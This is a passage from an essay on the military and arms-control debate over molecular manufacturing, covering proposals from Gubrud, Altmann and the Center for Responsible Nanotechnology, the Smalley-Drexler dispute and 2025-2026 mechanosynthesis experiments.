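He also wanted to complete nuclear disarmament, although he had just argued that nuclear weapons might stabilize a confrontation. He acknowledged that these positions conflicted, but said it was inexcusable to leave civilization exposed to nuclear annihilation when the major powers had no serious quarrel.

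Gubrud acknowledged that such arrangements could easily fail. In a serious crisis, he thought, even an ordinary exchange of threats would probably lead states to withdraw from a weak control regime. It would be much easier to set up controls in peacetime than to demand intrusive inspections once an arms race was under way. But arms control has no natural supporters except a public that fears war, and the public is least afraid in the calm periods when governments could achieve most.

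He concluded that only an integrated international security system, "in effect a single global regime", could prevent the next world war. He distinguished this from a world government, which might become a tyranny. Nations would agree on common laws and norms but keep control of their local laws. He did not explain what the system would do if a large member expelled the inspectors. Unless the system could force that member to readmit them, it would be the kind of weak regime he had warned about, but being able to do so would give it much of the power of a world government.

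### How defence and arms-control writers took it up

Admiral David Jeremiah, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, had raised the subject two years before Gubrud. He told a Foresight conference in 1995 that the military applications of molecular manufacturing had "even greater potential than nuclear weapons" to change the balance of power. *Nano-tech*, an article on a Stanford University website, quotes the speech. Jeremiah's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Gubrud's. He feared that policymakers would restrict the technology, hold back its commercial development and give an irrevocable advantage to whoever ignored the restrictions. Altmann adds that Jeremiah expected armed conflict to come from ethnic strife, migration and competition for resources, and that he imagined humanoid robots fighting for nations short of manpower or averse to casualties.

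Jeremiah was talking specifically about molecular manufacturing, but later writers were less careful. Kosal's *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* attributes almost the same sentence to unnamed "proponents", but replaces "molecular manufacturing" with "nanotechnology". This broadens the claim from factories that can make almost anything to a whole field, which also includes sunscreen and water-repellent clothing.

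A March 2002 overview published by the US National Defense University has the same problem. Altmann reports that it did not separate the medium-term aims of the US nanotechnology programme from visionary ideas such as nano-robots. It echoed Gubrud's warnings of instability and recommended reducing economic inequality and using the armed forces more to prevent conflicts than to fight wars. Those may be good policies, but the danger Gubrud described arises between rich and evenly matched states, so reducing poverty elsewhere would not remove it.

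That summer, in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) called for an "inner space treaty" covering the world of atoms and molecules. The article appeared in *Disarmament Diplomacy*, which Sean Howard edited. He outlined two versions of the treaty. The milder one would adapt the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to allow peaceful work and forbid weapons. The other would ban nanotechnological research and engineering altogether and treat the atomic world as a protected wilderness. Howard thought governments had to decide whether the danger lay in what others might do with the technology or in the technology itself, because a treaty could not combine the two approaches.

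Howard worried much more about terrorists and runaway replication than about rival states. His worst cases depended on self-copying machines, but he expected the first problems for arms control to come from improved chemical and biological weapons, which need no such machines. He compared the scientists of his day to the physicists of the 1930s, who knew that nuclear energy might be released on a large scale, doubted that it would work and carried on with their research. He warned that diplomats who waited until the danger was clear might be too late. He noted that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had had an unused agenda item on new weapons of mass destruction since 1978, though he admitted that it was too deadlocked to take the item up.

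Altmann found the idea unconvincing. In his book, he argued that observers can detect a rocket launch from thousands of kilometres away, and few countries can afford many launches. But work on atoms and molecules goes on in ordinary laboratories everywhere, so inspection would be costly and very intrusive. A complete ban would also reach back over a century of science, including molecular biology and microelectronics. Howard had partly accepted this, writing in a note that the logic of his ban would extend to all nuclear energy and nuclear research.

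Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, had written with Gubrud in 2002 on the need for preventive control. Preventive arms control means limiting a military technology before armies deploy it. Altmann asked whether each foreseeable use would undermine existing treaties or the law of war, destabilize relations between states, or harm people and societies. His report of 2005 recommended seven measures:

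- a ban on scattered sensors smaller than several centimetres
- a ban on small arms and munitions that contain no metal, with updates to the treaty on conventional forces in Europe as new weapons appear
- a ten-year moratorium on non-medical manipulation of the human body
- a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, a human decision before any weapon is released
- a ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile devices smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres
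- a general ban on space weapons
- stronger conventions on chemical and biological weapons

None of these measures depends on molecular manufacturing. Altmann left it out of the report for lack of space, though he thought people should take it seriously because it did not obviously contradict the laws of nature. In *Military Nanotechnology*, he treated it separately from the applications he expected within ten or twenty years. A reader who thinks assemblers are impossible can therefore accept his whole list, including Gubrud's ban on space weapons. Altmann also wanted very intensive inspection rights and international criminal law in the long run, which comes close to Gubrud's integrated system.

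In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer, focused on the more speculative technology of molecular manufacturing because he considered it potentially the most dangerous form of nanotechnology. He thought that advances in ordinary nanotechnology might lead to similar capabilities even if Drexler's designs failed. He expected military build-ups to take weeks or months, compared with Gubrud's single day. In a note, he allowed that matched stockpiles of conventional weapons might stabilize some rivalries, but he called it naive to depend on this.

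Vandermolen also illustrated the argument about trade with Wal-Mart, which had bought more than $18 billion worth of goods from China in 2004. He asked what would happen to China's economy when Wal-Mart, or its customers, could make better goods at home. Oil exporters and shipping companies would suffer too, and isolationism might become more attractive. He wanted an international organization to develop restricted nanofactories before anyone else and distribute them, a plan he took from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. He rejected an American monopoly because a purely national programme might fall behind competitors that drew on scientists everywhere, and because the rest of the world would resent a sole nanotechnology superpower.

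### Whether inspectors could see it coming

Gubrud's remedy depends on inspection, which Drexler had thought hopeless because a laboratory could hide the work. Vandermolen made the same objection to a ban and added that almost every state, organization and individual would want the technology. According to Altmann, the Foresight Institute argued in its 2000 guidelines that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01% who evaded it.

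Altmann replied that no treaty could meet that standard, because verification is never perfect. Arms controllers instead ask whether it is "adequate", meaning that the risk from undetected cheating is smaller than the risk of having no limits. He also observed that most of the countries the United States feared were not leaders in high technology. His standard works well when hidden violations stay small, as a few concealed tanks do, but a concealed assembler can grow into a large industry.

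Gubrud answered that molecular manufacturing would have to become a large industry before it could equip an army. He thought the greatest threat was the mass of weapons, and that monitors could confirm that nobody was producing them or preparing to, though he did not claim that inspectors could find every laboratory. He and Drexler could both be right, because Drexler was talking about research and Gubrud about production. A build-up of millions of tonnes would need so much energy and raw material that it would be hard to conceal, especially with early machines that depend on vats and special feedstocks.

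The reply does not cover every case. Some dangerous weapons would not need mass production. Gubrud himself described insect-sized sabotage devices that could slip into a country and disable its weapons, and a workshop could make enough of them to matter without attracting attention. Also, if factories that make houses and solar panels can make missiles, a state could legally prepare for a build-up, and inspectors would see nothing forbidden until the build-up began.

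By then, on Gubrud's figures, other governments might have less than a day to confirm the report and decide what to do. The safest response for each would be to start its own factories, so the report could set off the race. If the machines were early ones that took months to build an arsenal, the same inspectors would give governments time to negotiate.

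## The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's case for controlled factories

Gubrud wanted inspectors to watch government-owned factories. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American policy group, thought it safer to build the limits into the factories themselves. Under its plan, an international programme would develop the first nanofactory and then give almost everyone copies that could not make weapons. Vandermolen borrowed his plan from this one. The obvious weakness of the Center's plan is that someone has to decide what the factories can make, yet the Center firmly opposed any monopoly on the technology.

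### The Center and its aims

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center in December 2002, with Phoenix as director of research and Treder as executive director. It was based in New York, was affiliated with the non-profit World Care, and paid nobody. The clearest short account of the founders' views is *Revolution in a Box* (2006), an e-mail interview by the futurist Jamais Cascio. They told him they had worked on the Center instead of pursuing paid careers.

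The Center took a position between "resignation", which meant giving up on managing the technology, and "relinquishment", which meant giving up the technology itself. It wanted molecular manufacturing developed soon because it considered the technology dangerous. It argued that somebody would develop it anyway, so the only realistic alternative to responsible development was irresponsible development. Its first aim was to prevent a new arms race, and its second was to prevent a monopoly by one nation, bloc of nations or corporation. It also wanted to share the benefits widely, regulate the environmental effects and avoid severe economic disruption.

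The first two aims conflict, because an arms race ends most surely when one side has all the weapons, and the surest way to prevent a monopoly is to let everyone have the factories. In much of its writing, the Center tried to find a way to avoid both outcomes.

Treder and Phoenix reached a fair number of people for two volunteers. Treder presented their proposals at an academic conference in Darmstadt in 2003, which he described in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of MNT*. In February 2005 the Center presented an early version of Phoenix's *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) to a US National Academy of Sciences committee organized for an inquiry that Congress had required. That August the Center formed a task force of more than sixty people. Its main writings on war and control appeared between 2002 and 2008. GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014*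 (2014) still lists him as director of research, and the Center's website was still online in June 2020, though it is unclear how active the Center was by then.

### Why it expected an unstable arms race

Phoenix made the argument in "Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning", a 2003 article for the Federation of American Scientists that KurzweilAI reprinted. Treder restated it for general readers in his 2005 essay for IEET. Both men agreed with Gubrud that a race would be unstable, but they focused more on how quickly engineers could invent weapons.

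An engineer today may wait months for a prototype, so much of the work goes into making sure it has no mistakes. A nanofactory could make a prototype in hours, for no more than the unit cost of mass production. The founders compared this to two kinds of computer chip. A manufacturer has to finish designing the first kind before making it, and a team may spend several months on the design because a single error can cost millions of dollars and cause months of delay. Users can reprogram the second kind in seconds, and one person can design for it in a week or two. The founders expected most engineering to become like designing for the second kind. They suggested that rocket companies, which then needed at least three months between one unmanned spacecraft and the next, could launch a newly built one daily.

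Once a weapon worked, Treder wrote, a state could produce vast numbers of it overnight, which would make the state's strength very hard for an enemy to judge. Spies could count the missiles a country had today, but its strength next week would depend on its weapon designs and the factories available to build them. Treder thought this uncertainty might make governments cautious, but might also tempt them to strike before their rivals could arm. Governments would also have less time to respond to an attack, and an attacker could destroy their visible forces more precisely.

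The Center also expected many more states to take part. Building nuclear weapons requires large industrial projects that other states can track. Phoenix guessed in 2003 that developing molecular manufacturing might cost billions of dollars, but that the price might fall to $100 million within a decade, which many countries and companies could afford. Twenty armed states would form 190 possible pairs of rivals, compared with the one central rivalry of the Cold War. Treder added that groups inside a country could arm themselves in the same way, leading to repeated coups or civil wars.

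He argued that nuclear deterrence and trade had together prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing would weaken both. Gubrud had already made the argument about trade. The argument about deterrence adds to Gubrud's because states would be uncertain about an enemy's capacity as long as the same factory could make many different things at short notice, even if factories could not double in hours.

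But uncertainty can also deter an attack, as hidden submarines did during the Cold War. A government that cannot tell how many small factories its rival has hidden cannot be confident of destroying them all. Treder's argument is strongest when a rival is known to be arming but has not yet had time to hide anything.

### The comparison with the Incas

Treder's essay "Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel" was one of eleven by task force members that the Center announced in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006). The title plays on *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, Jared Diamond's history of why some societies conquered others. Treder compared a war fought with nano-built weapons to the Spanish conquest of the Incas, and claimed that a sole possessor of the technology could win quickly and then command the world. The founders, slightly more cautious, told Cascio that a medium-sized country that alone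 had the technology would be a superpower, and would very likely become the only superpower if it was ruthless enough.

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the town of Cajamarca with fewer than two hundred men. The Inca ruler Atahualpa was camped nearby with an army of tens of thousands. He came to meet the Spaniards with a large and mostly unarmed retinue, and they ambushed it with horses, steel swords and a few guns. By nightfall they had killed thousands and captured Atahualpa. The episode shows that greater numbers may count for little against unfamiliar weapons, and that a ruler who has never seen such weapons may badly misjudge the people carrying them.

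But Pizarro had much help. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, seems to have killed the previous ruler and started a war of succession, which Atahualpa had just won. Thousands of Andean people who resented Inca rule fought alongside the Spaniards. The conquest also took far longer than the ambush. An Inca army besieged the Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. Treder's claim that the sole possessor would command the world depends on the whole conquest being quick.

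The Incas also had no way of hurting Spain, whereas a government under attack today might have nuclear missiles and would have known for years that nanofactories were possible. Pizarro was heavily outnumbered and won with better weapons, used by men with long experience of them. A state with a new nanofactory would instead have enormous numbers of weapons that nobody had ever used in war. The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that better weapons can overcome a much larger army, but none to the claim that self-copying factories would give their owner an unbeatable lead.

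### One programme, then many restricted factories

According to KurzweilAI, the Center concluded in April 2003 that an "early, closely guarded, international development program" would probably retain the most control in the long run. The Center returned to this proposal repeatedly, and its parts form a sequence.

Governments would have to begin early. Phoenix thought that a country with an established programme of its own would be less willing to join an international one, and that falling costs would let more groups work alone every year. Setting up an international administration might also take as long as twenty years, Treder said in a press release by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology.

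The programme would then build the first nanofactory under guard. Phoenix expected this to take well under a year once someone had a working assembler, because engineers could design the rest in advance. Diplomats would have no time to argue about the rules then, so they would need to agree on them beforehand.

After that, the administration would distribute factories as widely as possible. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Phoenix and Treder based their plan on a fairly large, self-contained and centrally controlled machine, which they thought would not be inherently dangerous. The administration would seal each factory, track it and restrict what it could make. "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might," Treder said in a news item published by the Foresight Institute.

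Phoenix had sketched the restrictions in *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology* (2002). The factories would not make certain weapons, drugs or dangerous nanobots, and companies could charge for their own designs. Otherwise people could design whatever they liked and give it away. The most important product to forbid would be an unrestricted factory, since anyone who had one could copy it and ignore the other rules.

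Phoenix also wanted some goods to be available with no added taxes or royalties, partly as a security measure. Anyone who could make water filters and computers for the price of the raw materials would have little reason to buy a smuggled factory, but people who were refused such goods or overcharged for them would have good reason to steal the technology or break the controls. This is the cleverest part of the plan, because cheap goods would leave the police with fewer people to worry about.

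The last element is administration, which Phoenix wanted three kinds of organization to share. Drawing on the writer Jane Jacobs, he described the three as having incompatible codes of ethics.

| Kind of organization | Typical rules | Job in the plan | What it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, such as an army or police force | Be loyal and obedient, shun trade, use force and deception where necessary | Keep dangerous products out of circulation and respond to emergencies | Fears change and tries to control everything |
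| Commercial, such as a company | Be honest and efficient, compete without force | Develop and sell products, and bring in money | Plans only a few years ahead and owes nothing to people who cannot pay |
| Information, such as a group of volunteer programmers | Publish everything, share freely, shun authority | Improve the system and design free products | Wants even secrets and private property to be free |

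Phoenix thought an organization that tried to follow more than one code would become corrupt or confused. His example was American companies that once hired men to beat up strikers, and so used a guardian's methods for commerce. He modelled his plan on the internet, which a government agency started, companies helped to pay for, and volunteers improved. Guardians would regulate the network of factories, businesses would charge tolls on it, and volunteers would fill it with free designs.

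### Whether the plan creates the monopoly it forbids

The plan would concentrate power both before and after the factories were distributed. Until the administration distributed them, only the programme would have the technology, which by the founders' own account would make a medium-sized country a superpower. Its laboratory would also have to be in some country's territory, within reach of an army. After distribution, the people who set the restrictions could lift them on the administration's own factories and make missiles while preventing every other factory from doing so.

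*Safe Utilization* addresses a different worry, that a large sealed machine under central control is safe only if the people who run the controls are trustworthy. Such a machine does prevent runaway replicators and makes casual misuse much harder.

Phoenix's three kinds of organization are a better answer, since no single body would run everything. If an organization took over work it was unsuited to, he expected the others to out-compete it or fight back. But only the guardians in his scheme may use force, so companies and volunteers could refuse to cooperate with guardians who exceeded their powers but could not stop them. Most constitutions deal with this by dividing the state's authority, so that courts and legislatures can restrain the police. Phoenix relied more on differences in outlook. He admitted that none of his three codes includes a rule that its followers recognize their limits,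 and that the government, which normally restrains other organizations, has the same failing. His account also implies that the balance might fail before anyone could restore it. He wrote that the Soviet Union had taken decades to collapse after applying guardian ethics to trade and information, and that nanotechnology would develop too quickly for such slow corrections.

By 2006 the founders were uneasy about central control. They told Cascio that even a locked-down world under a planetary dictator would not be safe, because the people in power might be "insanely stupid". They saw a substantial danger of disastrous abuse if a thousand people or groups had the technology and the other six billion were at their mercy, and they were not sure that a million or a billion owners would be much worse. They concluded that the world would need both control from above and solutions from below. This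 is a good argument against letting a few people hold the technology, but an international programme would start with only a few people holding it.

States are an even harder problem for the plan than the administrators. Free water filters may satisfy a village, but a defence ministry wants weapons that the controlled factories will not make, so free goods do not reduce its demand for an unrestricted factory. Phoenix recognized this in 2003, when he wrote that the plan might even deliver arms control "if nations could be restrained from developing independent, unmonitored" capability. Restraining them would mean searching their laboratories and using force if they refused. An administration strong enough to do that to a great power would resemble the dominant state that the Center wanted to prevent, while a weaker one could not stop governments from building their own factories.

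The same problem would exist inside the programme. If engineers from every member country learned how to build an unrestricted factory, each country could leave and build one, but if only a small permanent staff knew how, that staff would hold the monopoly.

The Center's replies deal fairly well with smugglers and accidents but leave the central controller in place. The plan may still be better than a race between national programmes. Governments that worked in the same laboratory would know a good deal about each other's progress, which would reduce the uncertainty Treder feared. Phoenix acknowledged that leaders would have to accept "giving up some control in order to retain some control".

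### Disagreements in the task force

The Center did not ask its task force to endorse this plan. Treder said they intended to start by defining the problems. Topics in the first collection included policing, human enhancement, and whether artificial intelligence was close to a rapid take-off. The founders told Cascio that about twenty articles were nearly ready.

Cascio, himself a member, used the interview to argue for more openness. He compared restricted factories with the software locks on films and music, which stop ordinary people from copying a disc for a friend but do little to stop professionals from selling thousands of copies. He expected restrictions on factories to prevent harmless uses and drive the worst ones underground. He thought the many experts and amateurs who could examine the underlying designs were best placed to find and repair a danger. His examples were open-source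 software, whose code anyone can inspect, and the response to the SARS epidemic, when researchers around the world had access to the virus's genome.

The founders conceded much of this. They said that open-source work could produce new weapons, but that shutting it down might not reduce the weapons much and would probably weaken defences. They thought a half-closed system, in which governments outlawed open-source production but illegal factories were still available, would be prone to danger from criminals and rebellious hobbyists. They also thought an open system would probably add little to that danger and would improve defences. Their own plan keeps free design legal but forbids unrestricted factories, so it would come close to a half-closed system if many of those factories leaked out.

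The founders still wanted regulation. They argued that a nanofactory could do so many kinds of harm that no single policy would suit all of them. Cascio's comparison with film piracy supports them in one respect, because a film company can survive thousands of illegal copies, while one unrestricted factory could be enough to defeat the whole system of controls.

Robert Freitas's essay "Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?" asked a question that he and Merkle had already taken up in their book. They argued that attempts to block the research would fail, and would mainly slow down the responsible groups working on defences. Freitas thought that effective defences against self-copying machines were feasible but would take considerable effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy had objected in 2000 that a defensive shield of this kind looked so "outlandishly dangerous" that he could not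 imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

Freitas's objection applies more directly to Joy's ban than to the Center's plan, which would speed up research and then restrict how the technology is used. But the founders admitted to Cascio that restrictions could also hold back defences. People who are not allowed to build attacking devices cannot easily test defences against them. Drexler's sealed laboratories were meant to solve this problem by letting people build dangerous things that could not escape.

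### The 2008 chapter and Phoenix's change of mind

Phoenix and Treder gave their fullest account of the risks in "Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The chapter repeats most of their earlier case about the arms race. They still expected many states to take part, and they wrote that someone could smuggle a starter factory more easily than a stick of gum. They qualified their argument about trade by adding that countries that no longer exchanged goods might still sell each other designs, although designs are so easy to copy that this trade might cause disputes over theft.

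Phoenix and Treder also gave reasons why governments might find war more attractive. A conqueror today takes over a ruined country and might have made more money by trading with it intact, but cheap manufacturing could let the victor rebuild quickly. Remote-controlled robots could occupy territory without risking the aggressor's soldiers. Phoenix and Treder did not expect the use of robots to spare civilians, because such weapons might make it easier to fight in populated areas. They also thought that autonomous forces mixed closely together could start a war by accident, but conceded that engineers might need far longer to write a smart weapon's software than to design its body, which would reduce the advantage of fast production.

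They also disagreed more openly with Gubrud, who had expected several countries to arrive at about the same time. They thought even a few months' lead might be decisive. They guessed that a factory and all its supporting equipment might double in as little as a few days, though they called this speculation. With a doubling time of three days, a ninety-day lead would allow thirty doublings, enough to turn a one-kilogram factory into about a million tonnes of equipment. At Phoenix's estimate of about 200 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, making that much would take roughly a twentieth of the electricity that the United States generates in a year. The founders answered in the 2006 interview that the factories would build solar collectors, which would repay the energy used to make them within days.

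Phoenix and Treder also considered what might happen if every government accepted that the first to develop molecular manufacturing should immediately disarm the rest. A government that developed it and had not been attacked could infer that it was first, so it should strike at once, while it was sure of its lead. But this inference could be wrong, because another government might have succeeded earlier and still be secretly multiplying its factories, or its leaders might have decided not to attack. Two governments could each conclude that they were first, and both would strike. Phoenix and Treder thought the struggle might end in a catastrophic war or produce a global dictator.

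Treder and Phoenix's view of global government had changed considerably since 2003. They had always warned that controls could become abusive, but now they listed destructive global governance as a catastrophic risk in its own right. A dictator might gain global power through a pre-emptive strike or by winning a longer war. An arms-control authority, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, could also do lasting harm, for example by restricting access to space so tightly that people never settled there. They also feared that restrictions would leave the public with no experience of handling hostile uses, and so less able to cope if the controls failed. Cascio had made much the same point. In their abstract for that year's conference, they said only that "some form of international regulation may be required".

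In 2014 Phoenix told GiveWell that the technology might develop in two ways. One or more governments might build it in a secret project like the one that produced the atomic bomb, or hobbyists and academics might develop it gradually in public. He now thought the public route was safer, "a reversal from his previous position" according to notes of the conversation, because it would have no military component, give people time to adjust, and make it less likely that one country gained a decisive lead. A secret project, he said, might succeed within ten years without any warning. It would need physicists and chemists, but not necessarily famous ones, so nobody might notice that they had stopped publishing.

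Phoenix was comparing the public route with a government project, and an open international programme would avoid some of the secrecy that worried him. But his new position gives up the main safeguard of the old one, because if hobbyists in many countries built the first factories, no administration could seal or restrict them before they spread. Phoenix still expected attacking with nanofactories to be much easier than defending against them. He suggested that a funder first ask a group of experts whether the technology was too dangerous for the public route as well.

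## Doubts that the technology or the weapons will arrive

Many scientists doubted that anyone could make molecular manufacturing work. The best known was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He was a leading supporter of the US government's nanotechnology programme and said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* had drawn him into the field.

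### Smalley's chemical objections

Smalley published two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. He thought an assembler would need a "finger" to hold each atom involved in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

Drexler answered in an open letter, and he and Smalley then exchanged three more. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced all four letters for *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler said that none of his proposals used fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. He argued that a machine could carry out precise chemistry without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

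Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it weakened Drexler's case. Enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and living things have never made steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. A machine that relied on enzymes could therefore make little beyond the materials of plants and animals, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

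Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its conveyors and arms would bring molecules together and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site could perform some of the functions of a solvent or catalyst. He expected each device, given well-chosen ingredients, to carry out about a million reactions per second, as reliably as a computer switches between one and zero. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary methods, and that controlling the position of molecules would extend what they could do.

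Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He agreed that two molecules will react if a robot arm pushes them together, but said they usually won't react in the intended way. All the atoms involved have to move along a particular path, and the arm controls only a few of their movements. Drexler had said that an engineer who got the wrong product could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley expected the reactions that worked reliably to make up "a very, very short list".

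Smalley's argument about water is the weaker of the two, and a strange one for a chemist to rely on. Manufacturers grow silicon crystals and diamond films without water, although they do not control where each atom goes. Drexler, who was not a neutral witness, wrote in a letter of June 2004 that he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusions but of none willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. The Foresight Institute reprinted the letter in *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*.

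The short list of reliable reactions is a serious problem for the military argument, because a nanofactory has to make all its own parts. If those reactions could produce excellent diamond blocks but not the tool tips or computers that a factory needs, a government would have a machine tool that could not copy itself, and would have to build each new one by some slower method. Neither man could settle the matter in 2003, because hardly anyone had tried such reactions.

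### The review that Congress asked for

Congress had meanwhile asked for an inquiry into whether "molecular self-assembly" could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In self-assembly, molecules jostle at random until they settle into a stable arrangement. The review committee found that manufacturers already made materials and simple devices this way. But each added part raises the chance of a mistake, so beyond some level of complexity almost every product has defects unless the process can also correct errors.

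The committee judged that the machines in Drexler's more ambitious proposal would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. As Open Philanthropy points out, the committee found no specific flaw in his calculations, but it had too few experiments to check them against. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it, and the tools for building these structures did not exist. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve.

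That conclusion casts more doubt on the numbers in the military warnings than on the technology's feasibility, though it is often quoted as a verdict on the latter. Gubrud's fifteen-minute replication time and the three hours in *Nanosystems* are the kind of prediction the committee considered unreliable. Real machines might be much slower, or might never work.

The committee compared Drexler's work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and with studies of space elevators that would use carbon nanotube cables. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. The committee did not know whether Drexler's factories would turn out like rockets or like space elevators, so it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

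Other British and American scientists gave narrower reasons for doubt, which Open Philanthropy collected. Britain's Royal Society had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed work that such machines were possible, though it gave the subject only a couple of pages. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected the method to work with only a limited range of materials. Another physicist, Richard Jones, could not see a route from soft machines made of biological molecules to the hard, dry machinery of a nanofactory, but he could not rule one out on specific technical grounds.

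### What experiments had shown by 2026

The most direct test of Smalley's objections comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its papers have many co-authors, including Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures the electric current between them. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, reversed this arrangement. They stood tall molecules on a flat surface and brought a broad, flat silicon chip up to them. Each molecule can then act as a tip to image the chip and as a tool to add or remove its atoms.

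Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to place carbon. Their tool was a cage-shaped molecule on three legs, carrying a pair of carbon atoms under an iodine cap. The researchers first used voltage pulses to strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen coating where they wanted the carbon to go. They knocked the iodine off the tool, lined up the bare carbon pair with the gap and switched off the voltage. Then they pushed the two surfaces together, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper at each attempt, until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the carbon usually broke away from the tool and settled across the gap.

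This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The researchers repeated it nine times to draw an X of eighteen carbon atoms, and in other experiments they added a second pair to the first to make chains of four. Success rates for the different steps ranged from 84% to 97%. Multiplying the rates for the four transfers that produce two neighbouring chains gives about a 70% chance that all four succeed the first time. The experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or about −269 °C.

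*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same tool was less reliable on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. The researchers then designed a tool for removing silicon, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. It removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern about ten atoms in size and, in another case, to pick up a stray atom that an earlier step had left on the surface.

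Smalley was therefore wrong that any such system would need a liquid, at least for these reactions. He was partly right about pushing molecules together, since on an unprepared surface the tool worked as intended only about half the time. Its designers solved this problem as Drexler had predicted, by preparing the site and changing the tool. The few reliable reactions so far are adding carbon pairs, extending them once, and removing hydrogen or silicon.

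The error rates are also far higher than a factory could tolerate. A run of 163 successes shows only that the true failure rate is probably below about 2%, whereas Drexler calculated that an arm might misplace one molecule in 10^15. At 97% reliability per step, the chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake is less than 5%, and the assembler he described in 1986 would have contained up to a billion atoms. Picking up stray atoms is a start, but a factory would have to find and repair its own mistakes without physicists studying the images.

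| Step towards a self-copying factory | Position in the 2026 experiments |
|---|---|
| Make or break a chosen bond by mechanical positioning | Done, with carbon, silicon and hydrogen |
| Add new material to what is already there | Done once per site, giving chains of four carbon atoms |
| Correct a mistake | Done in a simple form, by removing stray silicon atoms |
| Build a rigid three-dimensional part, such as a gear or an arm | Not done |
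| Reload a tool and use it again | Not done; Cowie and colleagues move to a fresh molecule after each carbon transfer |
| Work at a million operations per second | Not done; Cowie and colleagues take a new image after each small advance |
| Build a molecular machine that does this chemistry itself | Not done; the chemistry needs a laboratory microscope |
| Run a factory that makes another factory | Not done |

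The evidence also has weaknesses. Both 2026 papers are preprints, and everyone who wrote the second works or has worked for the company, which treats the underlying data as proprietary. The researchers identify their products mainly by comparing microscope images with simulations, and Blue and colleagues admit that images alone cannot determine the exact type of bond between the carbon atoms. Confirmation by an independent laboratory would be much stronger evidence than another pattern from the same laboratory.

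The company has also been the subject of large promises. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) announced 40 million Canadian dollars to help it become the first to commercialize such manufacturing. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described this as part of a five-year project costing 220 million. Arya (2019), a local member of parliament, went further in *innovation in nano technologies* and called it "the world's first nano-factory". Seven years later, the company's X of eighteen atoms is impressive chemistry but does not amount to a factory.

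Other researchers use atomic-scale lithography, in which a microscope tip uses electric current to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon, and ordinary chemistry then acts on the exposed spots. The National Research Council reported that Australian scientists had used this method by 2004 to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a crystal. The method may be very valuable for computers, but it makes patterns in a surface and does not build machines.

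Drexler prefers to start with proteins and DNA. He told Open Philanthropy about a device like a 3D printer, made of biological molecules and working in solution, that would place building blocks to within about a nanometre. Its parts would be too floppy to position small molecules, so engineers would have to use it to make stiffer successors, a transition that Jones could not picture.

### The record of forecasts

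Phoenix wrote in 2003 that molecular manufacturing would arrive within three decades and perhaps in ten years. The shorter period ended in 2013, and the longer one ends in 2033. By 2015 he and Drexler were telling Open Philanthropy that a form of it powerful enough to change society might be possible within another decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. That decade has also passed. Nobody met those conditions, but a forecast that depends on outside funding should account for the likelihood that the funding will not come.

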